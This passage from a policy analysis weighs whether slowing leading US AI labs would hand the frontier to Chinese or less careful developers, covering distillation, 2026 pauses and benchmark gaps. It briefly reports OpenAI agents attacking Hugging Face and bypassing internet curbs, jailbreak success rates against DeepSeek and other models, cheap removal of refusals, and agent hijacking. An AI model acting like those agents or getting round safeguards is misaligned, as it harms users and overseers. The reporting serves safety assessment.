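| US computing power relative to China's | Lead in months, institute's conversion | Lead in months, Alexander's conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 (Institute for Progress) | 13 | 14–29 |
| 10 to 1 (Alexander) | 11 | 12–24 |
| 9 to 1 (Parrack) | 10 | 11–23 |
| 5.3 to 1 (Federal Reserve) | 8 | 9–17 |

These figures are guesses at how far behind Chinese companies would be without drafting. If the lag were eight months, they would be only a month further behind than they are now, and drafting would hardly matter. If it were 29 months, drafting would be the main reason they are as close as they are.

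ChinaTalk estimates that followers would lag by 13 to 14 months if they could not draw on the leaders' work, adding 6.5 months for distillation to a measured lag of six or seven months. It suspects the real figure is somewhat higher because the institute counted only distillation and left out cheaper data, stolen secrets and proven methods. Parrack's lower ratio suggests a shorter lag. Thirteen and a half months is a reasonable working estimate, but ten would not be surprising.

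### The overtaking formula with drafting

Suppose that drafting is worth 6.5 months to a follower that is seven months behind, and let *f* be the share of this gain that it loses when the leaders slow down. The overtaking time becomes

T = (7 + 6.5f) / (1 − s)

where s is still the leader's speed as a share of normal.

If *f* is 0, the follower keeps all its gains and continues at its normal pace, so the formula doesn't change. If *f* is 1, the result is the same as if the lead had been 13.5 months from the start.

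A developer seven months behind could need 13.5 months to catch up, because copying a model can bring a follower up to that model's level but cannot easily take it further. If every American company stopped, Chinese companies would keep distilling the existing American models and draw almost level, perhaps within seven months. They would then have nothing better to copy and would have to make the next advance with their own chips and ideas. Without copying, they would have been 13.5 months behind, so they would not be ready to make that advance until 13.5 months after the stop.

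| Share of the drafting gain lost | Full stop (months) | Half speed (months) | Three-quarter speed (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| Half | 10.25 | 20.5 | 41 |
| All | 13.5 | 27 | 54 |

This is an illustration, and the bottom row is an upper limit that depends on several assumptions:

- All the leading American companies slow down together. If Anthropic slows alone, Chinese companies can distil OpenAI's models instead and lose very little.
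- Chinese companies' own resources keep growing fast enough to hold them 13.5 months behind a leader at normal speed.
- Nothing they have copied helps them go beyond the leader's level.

The last assumption is probably too strong. A company that has copied a good coding model can use it to write software for its own research and can start its next round of training from a better model. It would keep some of the gain, so the middle row seems more realistic than either extreme.

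Slowing the leading developer would slow its American rivals only a little. They have comparable computing power, so they would not be far behind even if they couldn't build on the leader's advances.

Without the drafting gain, the American companies together could delay a dangerous capability by up to 13.5 months instead of seven, just within the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

The longer limit applies only to capabilities that no one has yet. Followers could still copy today's American capabilities about as quickly as before, and some would publish the results as open-weight models. Followers' reliance on the leader's work therefore protects the leader's position for longer than it protects the public from the spread of capabilities the leader has already released.

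### Limits on computing power and automated research

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would use up part of the US lead but probably not all of it.

One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the step before, so giving up a large share of that power delays a developer less than one might expect. By the institute's conversion, American companies would lose 3.25 months if they halved their computing power and 6.5 months if they gave up three-quarters of it. With a seven-month lead, they could do either and stay ahead, though only barely if they gave up three-quarters.

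Halving computing power is also different from going at half speed. A leader at half speed falls another half-month behind its original schedule every month. A leader that halves its computing power, and then lets it grow at the usual rate, falls 3.25 months behind its schedule and stays there. Its lead shrinks even less if followers rely heavily on copying American models, because the models available to copy are then less capable.

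A fixed ceiling would be riskier. If American companies could never use more than a certain amount of computing power, Chinese companies would gain on them for as long as China's supply of chips grew. Starting from a sixteenth of the American level, Chinese companies would need four doublings to catch up, so the United States would keep its advantage for a while but eventually lose it.

The delay caused by limits on automated research is harder to estimate in months. The institute's conversion comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, so it is little help in estimating how much a developer would slow down by giving up AI researchers. If a follower automated its research while the leaders held back, the leaders could lose more ground every month, rather than a fixed amount once.

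Parrack thinks the American advantage in computing power would become more valuable at that point. A country with nine times as much could run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. That would help the United States recover if it resumed in time, but it does not settle how long the companies could safely wait, because even a small Chinese automated workforce might outpace an American one that was switched off.

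### Longer holds before release

ChinaTalk's other case, a longer hold on finished models, leaves the companies' internal progress alone and delays what followers can copy.

Suppose the best Chinese models are seven months behind the best American ones, and American companies release each model as soon as they finish it. Then suppose the American companies start holding each model for six months before releasing it.

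If Chinese companies gain nothing from following American ones, they keep their old pace. They remain seven months behind the models inside the American companies but only one month behind the models the public can use. Public rankings would make it seem that China had almost caught up.

If instead they depend entirely on released models, they fall back by six months. They are then 13 months behind the models inside the American companies and still seven months behind the public ones, so the hold has nearly doubled the true American lead.

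The truth is presumably between these two cases. American companies stay ahead in both, so ChinaTalk expects longer holds to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. The companies would lose some revenue, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

A hold does not stop every kind of drafting. Employees can change jobs or talk to friends, and spies can steal secrets or the model itself. The longer a company withholds a valuable model, the more reason others have to steal it. Followers would benefit less from stolen research notes than from a model they could query millions of times, but a stolen copy of the weights would wipe out the effect of the hold.

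mtslive's *America First* also argues that coordination between US laboratories might slow open models elsewhere, with no treaty needed. The author admits that this is speculation without much evidence, and asks for a measure of how much of each new foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones. Such a measure would help to fix *f* in the formula. A long hold would provide something close to it: the more the public gap shrank, the less Chinese companies had depended on new American models.

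### What followers could do alone

There are good reasons to doubt that Chinese companies are as dependent as these estimates suggest.

One is that they have made important discoveries themselves. AI Under Heaven says they lead the world in research on making models more efficient, and cites DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judging by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin, and 80,000 Hours says that more and more of them are staying in China to work.

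ChinaTalk replies that American innovations outnumber Chinese ones, and that Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too. It also cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason why labs with less computing power would find better methods faster than labs with more. This is a good argument against the idea that Chinese companies are secretly ahead in software, but it does not show that they would be helpless without American models.

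Not every Chinese laboratory distils American models on a large scale. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distil* objects that people in Washington have turned an accusation against three laboratories into a story about the whole country. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters has since reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into mainstream industry. But much of this work aimed to make smaller, cheaper models for particular jobs. A factory distilling a model to check parts, for example, is little evidence of whether DeepSeek could advance alone.

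ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is a more useful case because its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. According to AI Under Heaven, the Chinese outlet LatePost instead reported that distilling Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard to pull ahead. If ByteDance obeys the ban and still stays close to the frontier, the estimates of distillation's value are too high.

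Zhang's reasoning supports the idea that a follower cannot pass the leader by copying. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, expressed a similar worry in 2024, saying that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate as well as imitate. But both men were describing a habit they wanted to change. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories distilled Claude, instead of building their own infrastructure, "just to be fast". If they had nothing new to distil, they could build the infrastructure. They would lose time at first but might return to roughly their old pace within a year or two.

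This is perhaps the best objection to the 13.5-month figure. The figure is an estimate of what might happen if drafting suddenly became useless and Chinese companies did nothing to adapt. The longer a slowdown lasts, the less safe it is to assume they won't adapt.

Their pace also depends on chips, which they would still have if American training slowed. Chan testified to a House committee that both US export controls and a shortage of capital limit Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups. 80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these legally, smuggle others and rent many more in foreign data centres.

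The model Kimi K3 combines both kinds of dependence. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House said Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand, with data taken illicitly from American laboratories.

China's own chips are improving. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100 at a third of the price. China's larger problem is quantity. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips. By the institute's conversion, each doubling of China's computing power relative to America's would shorten the American lead by 3.25 months, whether the chips came from Huawei or from looser export controls.

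Parrack also considers the possibility that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. If four equally equipped companies combined their chips, the joint project would have four times the computing power of each company. By the same arithmetic, this would be worth 6.5 months, as much as distillation. But Hindustan Times reports that each of America's technology giants has a larger number of advanced chips than all of its Chinese competitors combined. A single Chinese project would therefore still have fewer chips than Google, although Google uses many of its own to serve customers.

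Together, these objections make it unlikely that Chinese companies would stall if American ones slowed down. They would more likely slow somewhat, mostly in the first year.

### Cutting distillation off

Anthropic and OpenAI are already trying to block one of the channels, distillation, by hiding their models' full reasoning and using automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says the success rate of people it hired or assigned to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its model refuses, and its measures might reduce its revenue by 5–7%, according to Hindustan Times.

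If restricting distillation worked completely, the American lead would grow towards 13.5 months before anyone slowed down. The bottom row of the table would then be the ordinary estimate, and it would no longer matter how much followers lost during the slowdown. Anyone who wants to pace the frontier therefore has a reason to restrict distillation first.

But there are reasons to expect a smaller effect. The figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. ChinaTalk describes a large Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude. Some of the sellers also offer their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can reconstruct plausible reasoning from an answer and a short summary, and that training on these reconstructions works well.

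Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. A model that writes software has to give its user the code, and anyone can test whether the code works. Followers may therefore keep copying coding ability, the skill most useful for automating AI research.

Some early evidence comes from the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, up from an estimate of three to six months in September. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it can get fewer advanced chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly having to deal with the new defences against distillation. On one widely used index, the best American model scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese model scored 47.

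The nine-month figure must be a projection. Even if Chinese developers stopped work, their lag would grow by only one month per month, so it could not have gone from six months to nine between September and November. The index had also changed its method in the preceding weeks, which accounts for part of the difference in scores. The United States restricted chip rentals at about the same time as the companies restricted distillation, so it is hard to tell which is slowing Chinese laboratories. ByteDance may help to separate the two effects if it is keeping to its ban on distillation, because the defences against distillation should then have little effect on it, while the chip restrictions should affect it as they affect its competitors.

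## What rivals did when leading laboratories slowed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down more than once in 2026, which provides a little evidence about how their rivals respond. If slowing the leading developers hands the frontier to less careful ones, the rivals should have kept their old pace and gained on the two companies.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The first slowdown was Anthropic's delay of Claude Mythos. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches, a programmer's blog that is sceptical of the company. The delay applied only to the general release. Partner organisations were using a preview by April, and Anthropic kept selling other models, including Opus 4.7.

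OpenAI paused some of its training in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios reported that the company stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that month to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, although no formal agreement bound the AI companies. The mood did not last long, and on 3 September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

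By 25 September OpenAI had paused again, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at least where the work involved tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

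The length of the September pause is unclear. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, by 18 November. Either training had resumed well before then or the model was nearly finished when the pause began.

Anthropic moved the start of *pretraining* for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns its basic abilities from a very large dataset. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei acknowledged in his notes to the essay that these would make up for some of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

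One of two other restrictions Anthropic announced at the same time was a hold on general releases until the company gets better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes the hold as covering all new frontier models, while Tech Trenches describes it as covering only some. The hold did not affect Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November.

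The other was a 14-day wait. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, for the first two weeks its researchers may use it for safety work but not to make future models more capable. This slows Anthropic only slightly. If it trained four such models a year, its researchers would have to use the previous model for capability work for about eight weeks of the year.

### Rivals that matched a commitment

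OpenAI came closest to matching Anthropic. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing frontier AI development, and he supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The news agency ANI reported that he also pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, Amodei wrote, and the White House had recommended similar steps to the whole industry in an accord with the largest companies.

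On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Brockman published an essay of their own. It came out on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, so they had probably planned it before they read his. They proposed two principles for the industry:

1. Developers should limit how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, and relax the limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable.
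2. A developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it moves past each successive threshold of capability.

They did not offer to match Anthropic's delay. They pointed out that OpenAI's September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to enforce limits through government agencies and licensed auditors. UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

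OpenAI also promised to publish its progress on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. It wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI regards its perplexity figures as competitively sensitive. Publishing them regularly would make the next pause easier to study, because outsiders could see whether OpenAI's own progress had slowed. The figures would be less useful for measuring the gap between companies, because laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded.

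Other expressions of support seem to have had little effect on what companies did. Elon Musk backed Amodei's September essay, but by late October his company SpaceXAI had released another model, Grok 4.7. According to The AI Daily Brief, the signatories of the employees' letter in the summer included Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Senior staff at several companies therefore wanted help with pacing, but their signatures did not commit their employers to anything, and Google sped up that autumn.

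So the commitments that OpenAI matched concerned inspection and disclosure. OpenAI paused training in response to its own incidents, before Anthropic announced a delay. But Anthropic had decided on its delay by late October, about a month after OpenAI's second pause began, so it was not slowing down while its best-known rival continued at full speed.

### Rivals that kept going

Google released four models in about seven weeks:

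- It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September for selected partners and opened it to developers on 13 October.
- It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, again for selected partners, and opened it to the public on 10 November.
- It released Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster model for everyday work.
- It released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

Google held both Argon and Carbon back from the public for 13 days while trusted security teams tried them and Google adjusted its safeguards. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months. The 13-day figure comes from the dates for Argon in Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores* and Carbon's public release date in Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026).

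Google's executives spoke openly about the company's speed. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, wrote in a post that Carbon "shows the pace at which we're pushing the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*. On 30 November, the day Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he attributed the company's faster progress to AI systems that help develop their successors, but said human oversight would remain essential.

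Google would probably have released these models on much the same dates if OpenAI and Anthropic had never paused. It announced the first, Argon, only days after OpenAI's second pause, so it must have trained most or all of that model before then. Google also had its own reasons to hurry. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and then dropped it, and several leaders of the Gemini project had left, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*.

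Chinese developers kept going too. NDTV reported that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had counted 16 models from ten Chinese companies in September. By NDTV's own rough count, five American companies launched or updated 10 to 12 models that month. That averages at least two per American company and 1.6 per Chinese company, in a month when OpenAI paused training. But the American count includes variants and minor updates, and neither count covers an earlier month, so we cannot tell whether any company had changed pace. The number of releases is also a poor measure of how capable the models were.

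Some large companies did not try to take the lead. Siegler observed in August that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had said publicly that they were comfortable with others leading. Both companies are major investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit from the frontier without reaching it themselves. They were still trying to build frontier models, though less vigorously than others. People who argue that slowing the leading developers hands the frontier to less careful ones tend to treat every developer as waiting for a chance to overtake. Microsoft and Amazon seem to be exceptions, at least for now.

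### The gap before and after

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. The October scores below come from Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Google published the November scores with Neon, as reported in Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*.

| Developer | Late October | Mid-November |
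|---|---|---|
| Google | 59 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 61 (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Anthropic | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 59 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 57 (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Meta | 50 (Muse Wonder Full) | not given |
| Moonshot | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | not given |

Google was in first place about a month after OpenAI's second pause began. That fits the earlier estimate that the first developer to overtake a slowing American laboratory would be another American one. But Google led by only one point, which means little on this index, because the score for Opus 5.5 rose by one point between October and November although Anthropic had apparently not changed the model.

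Google does not seem to have kept first place for long. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* ranks Neon third overall, just behind two larger, slower models. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Artificial Analysis described Neon as a small improvement on Carbon, so Carbon was probably not one of those two. If it wasn't, other companies had retaken the lead within three weeks. The November column is a poor guide to who was ahead because Google compared Neon with models of a similar class, not with the largest ones.

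The index cannot show what changed between September and October, because Artificial Analysis introduced a new version on the day Google announced Carbon. It is a little more useful for comparing American and Chinese models after that date. In late October the best American model led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 13 points. In late November the gap was 18 points, according to scores reported by Tom's Hardware that seem to come from the same index. Small revisions to the scores might account for a point or two of the increase. China does not seem to have gained from the autumn's pauses.

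AISI's and Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leaders in hacking ability also show no sign that the gap had narrowed by October.

The Mythos hold is perhaps the most informative case, because it lasted four months and ended long enough ago for rivals to have responded. Anthropic had the model in February. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and AISI ranked its jump in hacking ability with that of Mythos Preview. An American rival needed about two months to come close to Mythos, or less if OpenAI had also held its model back before release. Kimi K3 came out five months after Anthropic had Mythos and was still significantly behind in the government tests of hacking.

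This case supports the premise that another American company will quickly fill the gap a careful one leaves, but not the claim that a Chinese company will. Anthropic was only withholding a finished model and could continue to develop new ones, so the case shows who takes the lead in public when a company delays a release, but very little about what would happen if a company stopped training.

### What such short pauses can show

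The pauses of 2026 were too short to test the reply properly. Even if the reply is correct, a six-week stop would not erase a two-month lead, and a two-week stop like OpenAI's in August could change the order only if the rival was already less than two weeks behind. So if nobody had overtaken the two companies, that would not have counted against the reply. Google did move ahead for a time, so it must already have been close behind or moving faster than before, and Kavukcuoglu says it was moving faster.

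The benchmarks are also too imprecise to detect delays this small. The best scores on Epoch AI's index rose by about one point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, a six-week delay amounts to 1.5 points and a two-week delay to half a point, which is too little for Epoch AI's stricter test to detect.

The new restrictions on chip rentals and distillation could also have held Chinese developers back while OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing down. The wider gap in November is therefore weak evidence that followers' pace depends on the leaders', or that leaders can slow down without losing their lead.

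Anthropic's delay has not yet had time to affect any comparison between finished models, because Anthropic's 2026 scores all come from models it trained before the delay. If a model takes six months from the start of pretraining to release, starting in early January instead of mid-November would move the release from mid-May 2027 to early July. Rivals' models would be compared with an older Claude for those six or seven weeks, and only then could the delay affect the rankings.

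The companies also kept releasing new products. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before his second. Customers had little reason to move to a competitor, so the commercial pressure predicted in the reply had hardly begun. WSOC-TV reported that Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, the company was joining an important set of stock indexes that day and index funds had to buy the shares. Still, investors do not seem to have regarded six weeks as a serious loss.

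Nobody outside Anthropic can check the original schedule. Tech Trenches objects that the company's own documents are the only evidence for the November date and the delay, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough for training to begin. If the model would have been late anyway, Anthropic slowed by less than six weeks, or not at all. Sceptics raised similar doubts about the pauses in August. Siegler mentions suggestions that the companies wanted to control their spending before going public, or had run out of computing power.

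The best evidence that the delay was real is the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October, before the announcement. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. It listed this among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something.

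The prospectus also made the delay public five weeks before most newspapers reported it, so rivals could have known about it in October. Google released Neon during those five weeks, but that is too little time to plan and train a frontier model in response.

Embedded evaluators could settle the question of the schedule next time by recording when a training run is due to start and later confirming when it did. METR's researchers had that kind of access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a period that includes the date of the prospectus. Evaluators would also need permission to publish what they found. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative about the speed of the company's progress.

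## Whether the developers who would take over are less careful

If a slowing leader loses first place, the strong form of the reply also needs the new leader to be less careful than the old one. A company can be careful in some ways and careless in others, so it helps to ask whether it:

- trains its models to refuse harmful requests, even from users who try to get round the refusals
- tests its models for dangerous abilities before release
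- publishes a policy on what it will do if a model proves dangerous
- protects its weights from theft
- withholds a model that it thinks is too dangerous to release

Outsiders can measure refusals for themselves. For the rest they depend mostly on what companies disclose.

### Refusing harmful requests

The best-known comparison dates from September 2025, when CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones. One test used a common *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models to 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. CAISI also tested the models as agents carrying out tasks on a simulated computer. Agents built on R1-0528 were about 12 times as likely as the American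 ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so the test left out any filters on DeepSeek's own service. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

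A later test by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, makes both doubts less important. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service. The model refused every direct harmful request, but when they tried to get round its safeguards, they succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. DeepSeek had not fixed a weakness that people had already publicised in its previous model.

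Other Chinese developers do better than DeepSeek. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes three tests of refusals:

- CAISI made 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- CAISI gave the model ten longer tasks in which it had to build a working attack on flawed software. It never refused.
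- CAISI asked sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but far more than the American models.

CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards against hacking partly depend on the request sounding malicious. This may explain why the nonprofit SaferAI got a worse result. GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. (*Dual-use* knowledge has both legitimate and harmful applications.)

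Greater capability does not fully explain why the American models have stronger safeguards, because those in CAISI's safeguard tests included Claude Opus 4.6, which CAISI considers about as good at hacking as GLM-5.2. However, CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers run alongside them, and GLM-5.2 without any. That is a fair comparison for someone who downloads GLM-5.2, but it does not show how well Z.ai protects the version it hosts itself.

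The evidence on Moonshot's Kimi models is similar. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks or attempting offensive operations in their tests. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure what those models could do, so the tests did not compare how often the models refuse.

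A high refusal rate is not always a good sign, since a model can get one by refusing harmless requests too. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore uses a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Of the 18 frontier models in the study, Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI (also called SpaceXAI), scored highest at 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions. Half of the models sometimes hedged and then helped anyway, which a simple count of refusals misses.

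DeepSeek's R1-0528 would also score poorly on this measure. In the 2025 test, it refused at most 6% of the malicious requests under the jailbreak, so its J could not have been above 0.06.

### Testing, policies and protection of weights

Anthropic says that as of 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these companies and lobbies for limits on their access to chips, so a second source would be useful. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is at least consistent with Anthropic's claim, since Z.ai published its own results for coding and other abilities but none for hacking ability, refusals or resistance to hijacking.

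A company can test a model without publishing the results. Chinese developers are in regular informal contact with regulators, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, and they may tell officials things they do not tell the public. The evidence therefore shows that Chinese companies disclose less, but only suggests that they test less.

The broadest comparison of company policies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators. None of the three Chinese companies in the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) had published a full safety framework, and the reviewers thought these companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own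 initiative. They gave Z.ai credit for some ability to respond to incidents and some protections against threats from its internal use of models. Alibaba had been more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

Mistral, a French company, had no full framework either and came last, so the problem is not specific to China. Some open-weight developers do test their models. The Institute of Foundation Models, the developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, published a long safety evaluation of its models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Each model gave 16,458 graded answers across 88 sets of safety questions. The developer also tested K2-Horizon as an agent on 311 tasks, some malicious and some harmless, and ran Kimi K3 and a smaller DeepSeek model for comparison.

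Protection of weights is the hardest part to compare. None of the index's 37 indicators specifically covers weight theft. Anthropic ranked first overall but was not satisfied with its defences, and it delayed a training run to strengthen them. An open-weight developer needs to protect a model's weights only until it publishes them.

### What changes when the weights are public

The UK's AISI says open-weight models carry "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

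CAISI treats its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because users can remove the refusals from their own copies. In the assessment of Kimi K2.5, a tester seems to have cut that model's refusals from 100% to 5% without much loss of ability, using less than $500 of computing power and about ten hours of work. These figures come from *Kimi K2.5*, a machine-written summary of the study, so they need checking against the original.

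If they are roughly right, differences in refusal rates between open-weight models matter mainly for casual users, because a determined group with some technical skill could remove good refusals nearly as easily as bad ones.

A developer can still withdraw a closed model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department cited national security in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release. Anthropic could comply because it controlled the computers the model ran on. On 30 June the government lifted its restrictions, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

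According to Forkast, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, four days after the British and American governments released their findings about its safeguards. Once the weights were public, no government could have suspended the model. Struppek and colleagues point out that a developer also cannot repair the copies people already have. It can fix the next version, but anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep it.

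Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, but ChinaTalk thinks that criminal syndicates or terrorists could get enough servers to run a Chinese model of that size. The Decoder notes that open-weight models also have benefits, since users can run them privately and cheaply, adapt them, and rely on them without fearing that a provider will change them or shut them down. AISI says governments have to balance these benefits against the risk of misuse.

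Defenders would be worse off if an open-weight model reached the frontier first. Dangerous capabilities now usually appear in closed models some months before they appear in open-weight ones, which gives defenders a head start. Anthropic says that, with early access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month. If the first model with that ability had been open-weight, attackers would have had it on the same day as defenders, unless its developer had given defenders access before releasing it.

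### How Beijing might treat a model like Mythos

China already regulates its AI companies, but according to ChinaTalk, its rules focus on politics. Developers have to register models that could shape public opinion, but the government does not seem to check releases for dangerous abilities in hacking or biology. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 apparently came out without close scrutiny.

This is limited evidence about what would happen with a more dangerous model. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which equals GLM-5.2 in hacking, to its customers, though it did not release the weights. Kimi K3 is more capable than GLM-5.2 but still well short of Mythos. UK AISI and CAISI report that it reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated network attack, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

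Tang Jie of Z.ai said in June that China would have a model on par with Mythos by the end of the year. In July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models and might bar some from public release. Later that month President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and called for systems to monitor its risks and respond to emergencies.

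Four ChinaTalk writers considered what Beijing would do with a model as capable as Mythos:

1. **Little intervention.** The developer publishes the weights, and the government perhaps tightens the rules afterwards.
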